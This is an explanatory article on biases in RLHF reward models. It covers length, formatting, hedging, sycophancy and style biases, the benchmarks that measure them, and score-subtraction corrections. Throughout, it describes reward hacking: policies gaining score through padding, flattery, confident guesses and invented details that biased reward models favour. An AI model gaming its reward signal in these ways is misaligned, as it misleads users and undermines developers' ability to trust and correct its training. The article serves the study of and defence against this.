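# Removing Biases from Reward Models: Reward Shaping, Data Augmentation, Adversarial Training and Variational Methods Compared

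## How a reward model acquires a bias

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers train it on judgments by people or another AI system about which answers are better, then use its scores to train a large language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

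Reward models tend to score answers higher for features such as length, bullet points, bold type, flattery and a confident tone, which often accompany good answers in the training data but do not make an answer good. A reward model has a bias when its score depends on such a feature. Even a slight preference for long answers can do harm, because a language model trained against the score will produce more and more of whatever raises it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in this way while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Methods for removing biases differ mainly in what they assume about those biases, and they need assumptions because of how reward models learn.

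### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The sources of these labels vary widely, as they do in the three open datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons in which human annotators judged long answers to open questions. Stack takes technical questions from StackExchange and labels the answer with more upvotes as chosen. RLCD uses no annotators. A language model writes both answers under different instructions, for instance with a request for unhelpful output appended to one of the prompts, and the instructions determine which answer is labeled as chosen.

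To get from pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

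The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. The loss also doesn't depend on why an annotator preferred an answer. The network can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the annotator cared about that feature.

### From scores to behaviour

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$. It starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually one that has already learned from example answers to follow instructions. Developers then look for the policy that maximises

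$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the reference model does and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms, optimise this objective by sampling answers and scoring them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on preference pairs, which a reward model has often labelled.

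The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write the KL divergence as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and move the reward inside the logarithm. For one prompt the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second is at its largest, namely zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

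Because of the exponential, a small bias in the score can have a large effect on the policy. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely and that differ only in that one has a bulleted list, and suppose the list adds 0.1 to the score. At $\beta = 0.04$, which Singhal and colleagues used in their standard runs, the optimal policy writes the version with the list $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.12$ the ratio is about 2.3. Real training moves the policy toward this optimum but stops well short of it.

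A larger $\beta$ restrains good and bad changes alike, because the penalty does not depend on whether a change improves the argument or adds padding. When Singhal and colleagues tripled $\beta$, the average answer on WebGPT after training shrank from 230 tokens to 120 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The score also fell, and simulated judges preferred the policy with the longer answers. On the other two datasets, the length hardly changed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

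A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. This shifts behaviour a good deal, even though it only selects among answers that the language model already writes. Suppose the language model uses a list in 20% of its answers, and the reward model's bonus for lists outweighs every other difference between answers. With N = 8, the share of returned answers that contain a list rises from 20% to 83%, which is the probability that at least one of the eight candidates contains a list ($1 - 0.8^8$).

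### How a mild imbalance grows

Length bias has been documented the longest. For each preference dataset, Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer in a pair was chosen, trained a reward model on the data, and then trained a policy against that reward model with PPO. All models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
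| Longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers computed the correlation across eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it. For the last row, they grouped answers into 20-token length bins and measured how much the score improved within each bin. On WebGPT the score barely improved within bins, which means the policy made almost all of its gain by writing longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

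A 56 to 44 preference for longer answers in the labels thus became a correlation of 0.72 between the model's scores and length. Part of the difference arises because the two figures measure different things. A reward model that only counted tokens would be right just 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, yet its scores would correlate perfectly with length. The trained model was only slightly more accurate, at 61.5%, so it had learned little besides length to base its scores on. Squaring 0.72 suggests that about half of the variation in its scores was associated with length.

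To find the rest of the explanation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. In most pairs with a wide gap, the longer answer had won. When the model was confidently wrong, it had scored the longer answer higher in the overwhelming majority of cases. The model appears to learn its length bias from a minority of easy pairs. Subsampling the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often did not always remove the bias. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.67 to 0.62.

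These results date from 2023, but the problem persists in newer models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites the same 56–63% range as the origin of a bias that training amplifies. Its baseline reward model, which was based on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and trained on a widely used preference dataset, shows this bias. The model chose correctly in 87.6% of test pairs where the correct answer was also longer or more heavily formatted, but in only 42.4%, below chance, where length and formatting favoured the wrong answer.

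A reward model can acquire a bias toward formatting from less than 1% of its training pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer with lists or bold type from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same text without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format. Without the added pairs, the model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding 0.14%, about a hundred pairs, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

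The 57.5% is weak evidence of a bias toward bold type, since with 200 test pairs it is only about two standard errors from an even split. The preference data contained no bold type, so if the effect is real, a likely source is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the language model from which the reward model started, which uses bold type and lists very often.

A reward model's biases also depend on who labels its training data. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compared, both human users and GPT-4 more often chose answers that were long, that contained bold type, lists or exclamation marks, or that opened by agreeing with the user. These preferences were usually stronger in GPT-4, which also favoured emojis and hyperlinks where humans did not. A developer who replaces human annotators with a language model therefore introduces some biases that the humans lacked. However, these counts cannot establish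 that labellers reward length for its own sake. In one set of human judgements, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, but some of the longer answers were surely more thorough.

### Why more of the same data does not help

A larger sample does not prevent a reward model from learning a shortcut, because the shortcut comes from a pattern in the data, not from a lack of data. In an example from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the longer answer wins in 80% of the pairs. A model that just counts tokens then reaches 80% accuracy, whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a hundred million.

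Liu and colleagues formalize the argument by dividing the causes of a label into two quantities. The contextual signal $S$ is how much better one answer serves the prompt than the other. The artifact $A$ is any difference between the answers that is visible without the prompt, such as length, formatting or a stock opening phrase. The label $C$ is 1 if the first answer is preferred. Hypothesis $H_0$ is that the artifact has no causal effect on the label, and $H_1$ is that it does. A sound reward model would behave as $H_0$ describes, but their Proposition 3.1 states that ordinary training cannot always distinguish the two hypotheses.

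The proof needs only one case. Let the label follow

$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha + \varepsilon)$$

with a constant $\alpha$ and a random error $\varepsilon$ that is independent of $S$ and $A$. Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_a$ are weights, unrelated to the KL coefficient. If $\beta_a = 0$, then $H_0$ is true; if $\beta_a = 1$, then $H_1$ is. Now suppose that quality and artifact are perfectly correlated, so that $A = kS + m$ for every pair, with $k$ positive. Begin in the world of $H_0$, where the artifact has no weight. Because $A - kS - m$ equals zero for every pair, one can add it inside the brackets without changing anything:

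$$\beta_s S + \alpha \;=\; (\beta_s - k)\,S + A + (\alpha - m)$$

The left side ignores the artifact, and the right side gives it a weight of 1. Both assign the same probability to every label, so they have the same loss on this sample and on any larger one from the same source.

Suppose that in the training data each unit of quality $S$ comes with two units of length $A$, and that the true reward is $3S$. The scores $3S$, $S + A$ and $1.5A$ then fit the labels equally well, and no training pair can distinguish them because length and quality always vary together. If a policy pads an answer by one unit of length without changing its quality, the first score stays the same, the second rises by 1 and the third by 1.5. Policy training and best-of-N selection both seek high scores, so they favor such padding if the reward model has learned the second or third score.

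Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the proposition is only that the hypotheses are *not always* distinguishable. At a correlation of 0.9, the pairs in which quality and artifact diverge still carry information. In ordinary linear regression, correlation between two predictors inflates the variance of their estimated weights by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Collecting more data could overcome this, but not two other obstacles. First, annotators may actually reward the artifact, in which case $H_1$ correctly describes the labels and further labels will only confirm it. Second, nobody observes $S$ directly. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions explain the same comparisons at any sample size, so a worthless feature can be indistinguishable from one that belongs in the score.

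Large datasets have produced less biased reward models. Wang and colleagues describe a dataset of 26 million pairs used to train a series of models with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on a standard benchmark. But its creators selected those pairs from a pool of 40 million. Curation of this sort uses human and machine labour to discard pairs that exhibit unwanted biases, which adds knowledge that the raw comparisons did not contain.

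### Irrelevant and partly informative features

How a bias should be corrected depends on whether the feature affects the true quality of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true quality of an answer does not change with it when the prompt and all other listed features are held fixed. A stock opening such as "Sure, here is the response:" is a plausible example, and a developer would lose nothing by removing its influence entirely. The definition is relative to a set of answers, usually the fixed audit data on which developers test a reward model, and the answers of an optimised policy may differ considerably from those.

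Length is not irrelevant to quality, because a longer answer can cover more of the question. But length also correlates with hedging, flattery and the padding that models produce when unsure. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) splits quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers properties such as trustworthiness and does not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of content in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and grows with length. On this account, a long answer may deserve to win because it gives the reader more information, but extra words without content add no quality.

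An experiment by Singhal and colleagues supports the distinction. They trained policies without a reward model, using only the length reward $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$, which is highest when an answer reaches a target length $L$. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. The researchers acknowledge that these judges may have favoured length. Yet picking the longest of eight samples won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer, at 141 tokens against 118 for the length-trained policy. The researchers guess that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by being more descriptive. A correction that removes everything correlated with length would remove that gain as well as the padding.

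### What a remedy has to add

Comparisons alone do not determine which features belong in the score, so every remedy has to supply an assumption or new information:

- Subtraction methods add a named feature, such as a token count, and remove its contribution from the score, from the model's activations or from the training data.
- Methods that limit the reward add a ceiling or a compression of the score, on the assumption that unusually high scores are the least trustworthy.
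- Data augmentation adds pairs whose label is known by construction, for instance an answer to the prompt set against an answer to some other prompt.
- Adversarial training adds answers found by attack, which score highly and which some other evidence shows to be bad.
- Variational methods add a limit on how much information about an answer the score may use, in the hope that the limit squeezes out the artifacts before the substance.

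Subtraction requires the most prior knowledge because it works only on a *named* bias, one that the designer can specify with a measurement, labelled examples or a benchmark. One line of code can measure length, but measuring flattery requires a collection of examples that somebody has judged. The other four families can also act on *unknown* biases, which nobody had specified when designing the correction, though how well they work has to be tested. Naming a bias also involves a value judgement, because whoever subtracts a feature decides that it should not count, and nobody can confirm that decision from the preference data.

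## Finding out which biases a reward model has

Before correcting a reward model, a developer has to test it for biases. The basic test uses pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt that differ in only one feature, such as length or a hedging phrase. If the reward model consistently scores one version higher, its score depends on that feature.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, express the result as a number. For a feature $A$, they compare answers that have it ($y_{A=1}$) with versions of the same answers that lack it ($y_{A=0}$), and average the difference in score:

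$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\,\big]$$

A positive value may only mean that the feature makes answers better, so establishing a bias requires an independent standard of quality. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, and count $A$ as a bias only if the judge picks the version with the feature less than half of the time. For a maths problem, the known solution can serve as the standard instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tests for flattery, padding and vagueness among other things, uses the majority preference of human raters, and reports that the preference model contradicted it in 39.4% of evaluations.

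The test is less accurate when the rewriting changes more than the feature being tested. Developers usually ask a language model to add or remove the feature, and a model told to make a review more positive may also tidy its grammar. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. If the original review is negative, the language model makes it positive, then turns the positive version negative again. RATE compares the scores of these two rewrites. This is fairer than comparing the positive version with the original, because both texts have been through the rewriter and its other changes cancel out as far as they are the same in both directions. If the twice-rewritten reviews score differently from the originals, the rewriter has changed something besides sentiment.

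### Length: experiment against correlation

Correlating score with length over an existing dataset is easier because it needs no rewriting, but it can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the quality that longer answers often have. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of measurement for five reward models, and their results conflict.

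Their experiment uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average) from these attempts. Llama then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution above the incorrect one as often after padding as before.

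| Reward model | Correlation of length and score | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, is biased towards long answers. It does no better than chance on solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% on padded solutions reflects their length rather than skill at maths. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. These models often score a wrong solution above a correct one because the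 correct one is wordy, whereas merely favouring the shorter of two correct solutions would do little harm.

The correlations, which come from a general benchmark called RewardBench 2, are positive for all five models. A developer who looked only at them would conclude that every model over-rewards length, and subtracting a length bonus from the four newer ones would worsen their actual bias on these maths problems. The disagreement may come partly from the difference in subject matter, but pooling answers to different prompts also distorts a correlation. When Fein and colleagues had the reward models score 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.32 in absolute value across the pooled answers, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the pooled correlation therefore came from differences between prompts. The smaller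 figure is the relevant one because policy training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt.

### Hedging, agreement, position and style

Fein and colleagues ran similar experiments on four sets of questions with known answers. To test for a bias against uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A hedged correct answer should still score higher than an unhedged wrong one. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, they extended the prompt with a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. For this test, they kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

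| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |

Hedging lowers an answer's score by 22.6 points on average. A mild penalty could be justified for correct answers, which are more useful when stated directly, but hedged wrong answers should score higher than unhedged ones, and mostly they don't. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in only 2.4% of cases. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of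 the time. A policy trained on such scores would usually get more reward by stating its guesses as facts.

A reward model without sycophancy should agree with wrong suggestions 0% of the time and with right ones 100% of the time, but no model reaches either figure. Even right suggestions did harm. When given one, DeBERTa picked the right answer only 60% of the time, on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion. Developers need to check both rates, because a correction that suppresses agreement in general would improve the rate for wrong suggestions but worsen the rate for right ones.

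The score can also depend on where the correct option appears in a list. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. The standard deviation across positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points on multiple-choice maths problems, but was at most 5.3 points on MMLU for the four newer models. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the others tended to favour the first. Reward models rarely score multiple-choice answers, so this bias probably matters less in practice than the bias against hedging.

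The last bias they report is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers used ten language models to compute how probable each of 4,800 answers was per byte of text. From each model's figure they subtracted the median of the other nine, to measure how much the answer resembles that model's writing. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues call this contamination of the reward. The evidence is weaker than for their other findings because they didn't vary style while holding quality fixed, so text that resembles Qwen's may just be better on average.

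### RM-Bench: nine pairings of style

Developers can test for length and formatting biases with *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger author. The errors can be as small as one word. In one pair, the correct answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one has "entanglement" instead. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but the incorrect one scored 4.66 when it also had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

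Each answer exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Here is an invented example of the accuracies that a biased reward model might produce, with the correct answer's style in the rows and the incorrect answer's style in the columns:

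| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | 72% | 45% | 33% |
| **Correct: detailed** | 88% | 71% | 54% |
| **Correct: detailed and formatted** | 94% | 85% | 70% |

The *Normal* score (71%) averages the diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style. *Easy* (89%) averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer is more elaborate. *Hard* (44%) averages the three cells above it, where the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

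A reward model without a style bias would have roughly the same accuracy in all nine cells. In the top row of this example, accuracy drops by 27 points when the incorrect answer becomes longer and by another 12 when it gains formatting, so length lowers accuracy more than Markdown does. The overall average of 68% doesn't reveal this bias, because a model with 68% in every cell would have the same average. A reward model that penalises elaborate answers would be more accurate on Hard than on Easy.

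Real reward models can score much like the invented one. Wang and colleagues report that the Gemma-based model in *Patterning in Practice* scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. In 2024, a leading reward model scored 46.6% on Hard. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models and found Hard scores from 44.4% to 69.4%. The 2024 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable because RM-Bench gives its four subject areas equal weight, whereas the 2026 averages appear to weight every pair equally.

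The 2026 averages also combine very different results across subjects. On Hard, all eight models scored above 88% on harmful prompts that call for a refusal, but seven of them chose correctly less than a third of the time on chat prompts. The chat answers contrast sharply in style, with the concise correct ones averaging 40 tokens and the formatted incorrect ones averaging 489.

### Harmless rewrites and matched flaws

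RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations that should not affect which answer is better. It applies them to pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark on which the best reward models exceeded 95% accuracy. Some transformations are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or a translation into Spanish and back. Others are specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program, or adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the incorrect code.

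Wu and colleagues mostly measure how often the reward model still ranks the better answer first, rather than looking at the raw scores. Putting quotation marks around an answer might justify a slightly lower score, but putting them around both answers shouldn't change the ranking.

Maths problems gave the clearest result. In RewardBench, every correct maths answer puts its result in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score had come from recognising the format. The transformations as a whole lowered the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing was among the milder transformations and lowered chat accuracy by 5 points. These figures date from March 2025.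 *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare training methods on Gemma and Qwen models.

A drop on reWordBench shows that a reward model is fragile, but often doesn't identify a feature that a developer could remove. RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues built to test a method for editing reward models, is more specific. Each of its 1,203 pairs matches a good answer with a "hacked" one that contains a single flaw from a list of 13. The flaws fall into five groups: false or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, answers to a different question, and polished writing that masks errors.

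Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for 784 of the pairs, which concern law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then inserted the flaw while preserving length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length is unlikely to explain a wrong choice. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

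The eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but their weak points differed. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, got every pair right for one type of broken reasoning, but only 21.4% where the hacked answer had lost its caveats. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise hedges and extends it to legal advice, where a missing caveat can be a serious error. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored below one with 3 billion, so size did not guarantee robustness.

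The top model on RewardHackBench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 54.7% on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about biases that the benchmark holds constant. RewardHackBench also cannot fully separate bias from lack of ability. A reward model may choose an answer that cites an invented authority because it overrates citations, or because it did not detect that the authority was invented. Only pairs of equally good answers can distinguish these two causes.

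### Searching for biases that nobody listed

All these benchmarks begin with a list of suspected features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy try to generate the list automatically, with a procedure that needs only the reward model's scores:

1. A language model reads several answers to a prompt together with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring answers. The instructions don't mention biases, so that it will not simply recite known ones.
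2. Another language model adds or removes each feature with minimal edits. The researchers measure how the edit changes the score and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the edited answer.
3. They keep the features with the best combination of a high reward and a low opinion from the judge. A language model proposes variations on these, and the cycle repeats.
4. The survivors face new prompts and rewriters from three different companies, followed by a manual check and a final test on unseen prompts.

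They applied this to the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. They found 17 candidate biases across seven of 20 topics, and 10 passed the final test. On political questions, the model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. On questions about made-up events, it rewarded invented quotations from named officials. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, it rewarded descriptions of the mistakes that get people caught.

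The triple spaces show why repeated variation helps. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model first proposed spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40. Its next variation, repeated words, lowered the score by 0.76. Extra spacing then raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces by 0.41. Few people would have included triple spaces in a list of biases to test. The invented quotations led the researchers to test false but plausible details in general. These raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

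The search also showed that a bias can depend on the topic. Across a broad mix of prompts, adding a list changed the score by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, but on requests for how-to guides it raised the score by 2.30. Lists may well suit such guides, but a test on mixed prompts would have missed the effect.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. It used 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B to derive six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from such candidates improved their results on RewardHackBench, which suggests that at least some of the candidates were real biases.

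Other researchers have looked for biases inside the reward model. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that a person can try to interpret. They did not find all the features that affected the reward, and they doubted that the method would work well as an unsupervised search. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had less success with it in early experiments, though they still consider it viable.

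### Features that no test varies

Automated search tests more features, but it still misses some biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases in a reward model and checked whether the language model would propose them. It did so most often when only some of the sampled answers had the relevant feature. A feature absent from every sample can enter the search only through a chance variation, as the triple spaces did. The procedure also discourages features that take heavy rewriting to add or remove, which largely rules out length. It detects a bias only where the judge disagrees with the reward model, so it misses any bias they share.

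Two methods applied to the same reward model can each miss biases that the other finds. Fein and colleagues found that a hedge lowers Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 27 points, yet none of the search's 17 candidates concerns hedging. The experiments by Fein and colleagues mainly cover questions with verifiable answers and would never have found the triple spaces. For the 13 topics where the search found nothing, there is no way to know whether the reward model is sound or the search was too weak.

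These tests also don't show which biases a policy will exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that a language model may never learn to write triple spaces, because such text is so unlike its normal output. Optimisation can also lead a policy to kinds of answers that appear in no test set, and attackers trained to fool reward models have found failures on such answers.

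## Subtracting a named bias from the score

If a reward model rewards length too much, the most direct remedy is to estimate how much of each score is due to length and subtract it. Suppose answer A has 100 tokens and a score of 1.0, while answer B has 300 tokens and a score of 1.5. Across many answers, scores rise by 0.4 for every 100 tokens. Subtracting 0.4 from A and 1.2 from B leaves A with 0.6 and B with 0.3, so A now ranks higher.

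That is the right result if B makes the same points as A in more words, but not if the question needed the detail that only B provides. The calculation is the same in both cases because it uses only the length of each answer and the average slope.

Corrections of this kind treat the score as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b\big(c(x,y)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a feature such as length, $b$ is the bonus the reward model gives for it, and $r^{*}$ is the score without that bonus. The developer has to name the feature and get the form of $b$ right. The methods differ mainly in how they determine that form.

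### A fixed penalty per token

The simplest method is to choose the bonus by hand and charge every answer the same price per token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

where $L(y)$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ is a constant. This assumes that the bonus grows in a straight line and has the same slope for every prompt. In the example, B leads by 0.5 points and has 200 more tokens, so any $\alpha$ above 0.25 per 100 tokens puts A first.

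*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a common penalty of 0.001 per character. English text has roughly four characters per token, so this is about 0.4 per 100 tokens, the slope in the example. But reward models score on different scales. If the two scores were 10 and 15, the same penalty would leave 9.6 and 13.8, and B would still win easily. If they were 0.10 and 0.15, it would leave −0.30 and −1.05, and the shorter answer would win almost every comparison.

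Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used eight reward models to rank 184 language models. The reward models scored answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally uses GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers then compared the rankings with those from GPT-4 and from human voters. The penalty improved most of the rankings, but it made one reward model's ranking worse and had no effect on another's, which they attribute to the difference in scale.

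A constant penalty can also become outdated during policy training. The value of $\alpha$ that removes the linear correlation between score and length is $\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)/\mathrm{Var}(L)$, and both quantities change as the policy's answers change. *ODIN* (2024), which proposes a different correction, makes this point about the covariance, though in its experiments a tuned penalty still improved policies' trade-off between win rate and length. More recently, Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

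### Fitting the length bonus

Huang and colleagues estimate the bonus from the reward model's own scores, which requires a collection of scored answers but no new labels or further training. In the basic version, they estimate the bonus for a 300-token answer as the average score of all answers of about that length. Subtracting this average leaves the part of the score that length does not predict.

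The result depends on how wide a range of lengths counts as "about that length". A narrow range contains too few answers for a stable average, and a wide one hides real changes in the bonus. Their main version therefore uses LOWESS, a standard technique for drawing a smooth curve through scattered points:

1. For each answer, take the fraction $f$ of all scored answers that are closest to it in length. With large collections, Huang and colleagues used one third.
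2. Weight these neighbours by $(1-(d/d_{\max})^3)^3$, where $d$ is the difference in length and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such difference among them. A neighbour of equal length gets a weight of 1, and the most distant one gets 0.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted points and read off its value at the answer's own length.
4. Repeat the fit with smaller weights for answers whose scores lie far from the curve, so that a few odd answers do not bend it.
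5. Subtract the final fitted value $\hat r(L)$ from the answer's score.

For a pair of answers, the corrected difference is

$$\Delta' = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \gamma\,\big(\hat r(L_1) - \hat r(L_2)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. The procedure is cheap, taking 30 seconds on a single processor for 300,000 answers. Because it fits the curve separately for each reward model, differences in scale do not matter. It can also correct a reward model that underpays for length, since the fitted curve may slope downward.

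Huang and colleagues assume that the data contain enough answers at every length and that the bonus changes gradually with length. Their third and much stronger assumption is that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths, so any average advantage in the scores of longer answers must be bias. If longer answers really are somewhat better, the curve includes that advantage and the subtraction removes it. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for some sets of prompts, such as those that all ask for brevity, and suggest adjusting $\gamma$ in such cases.

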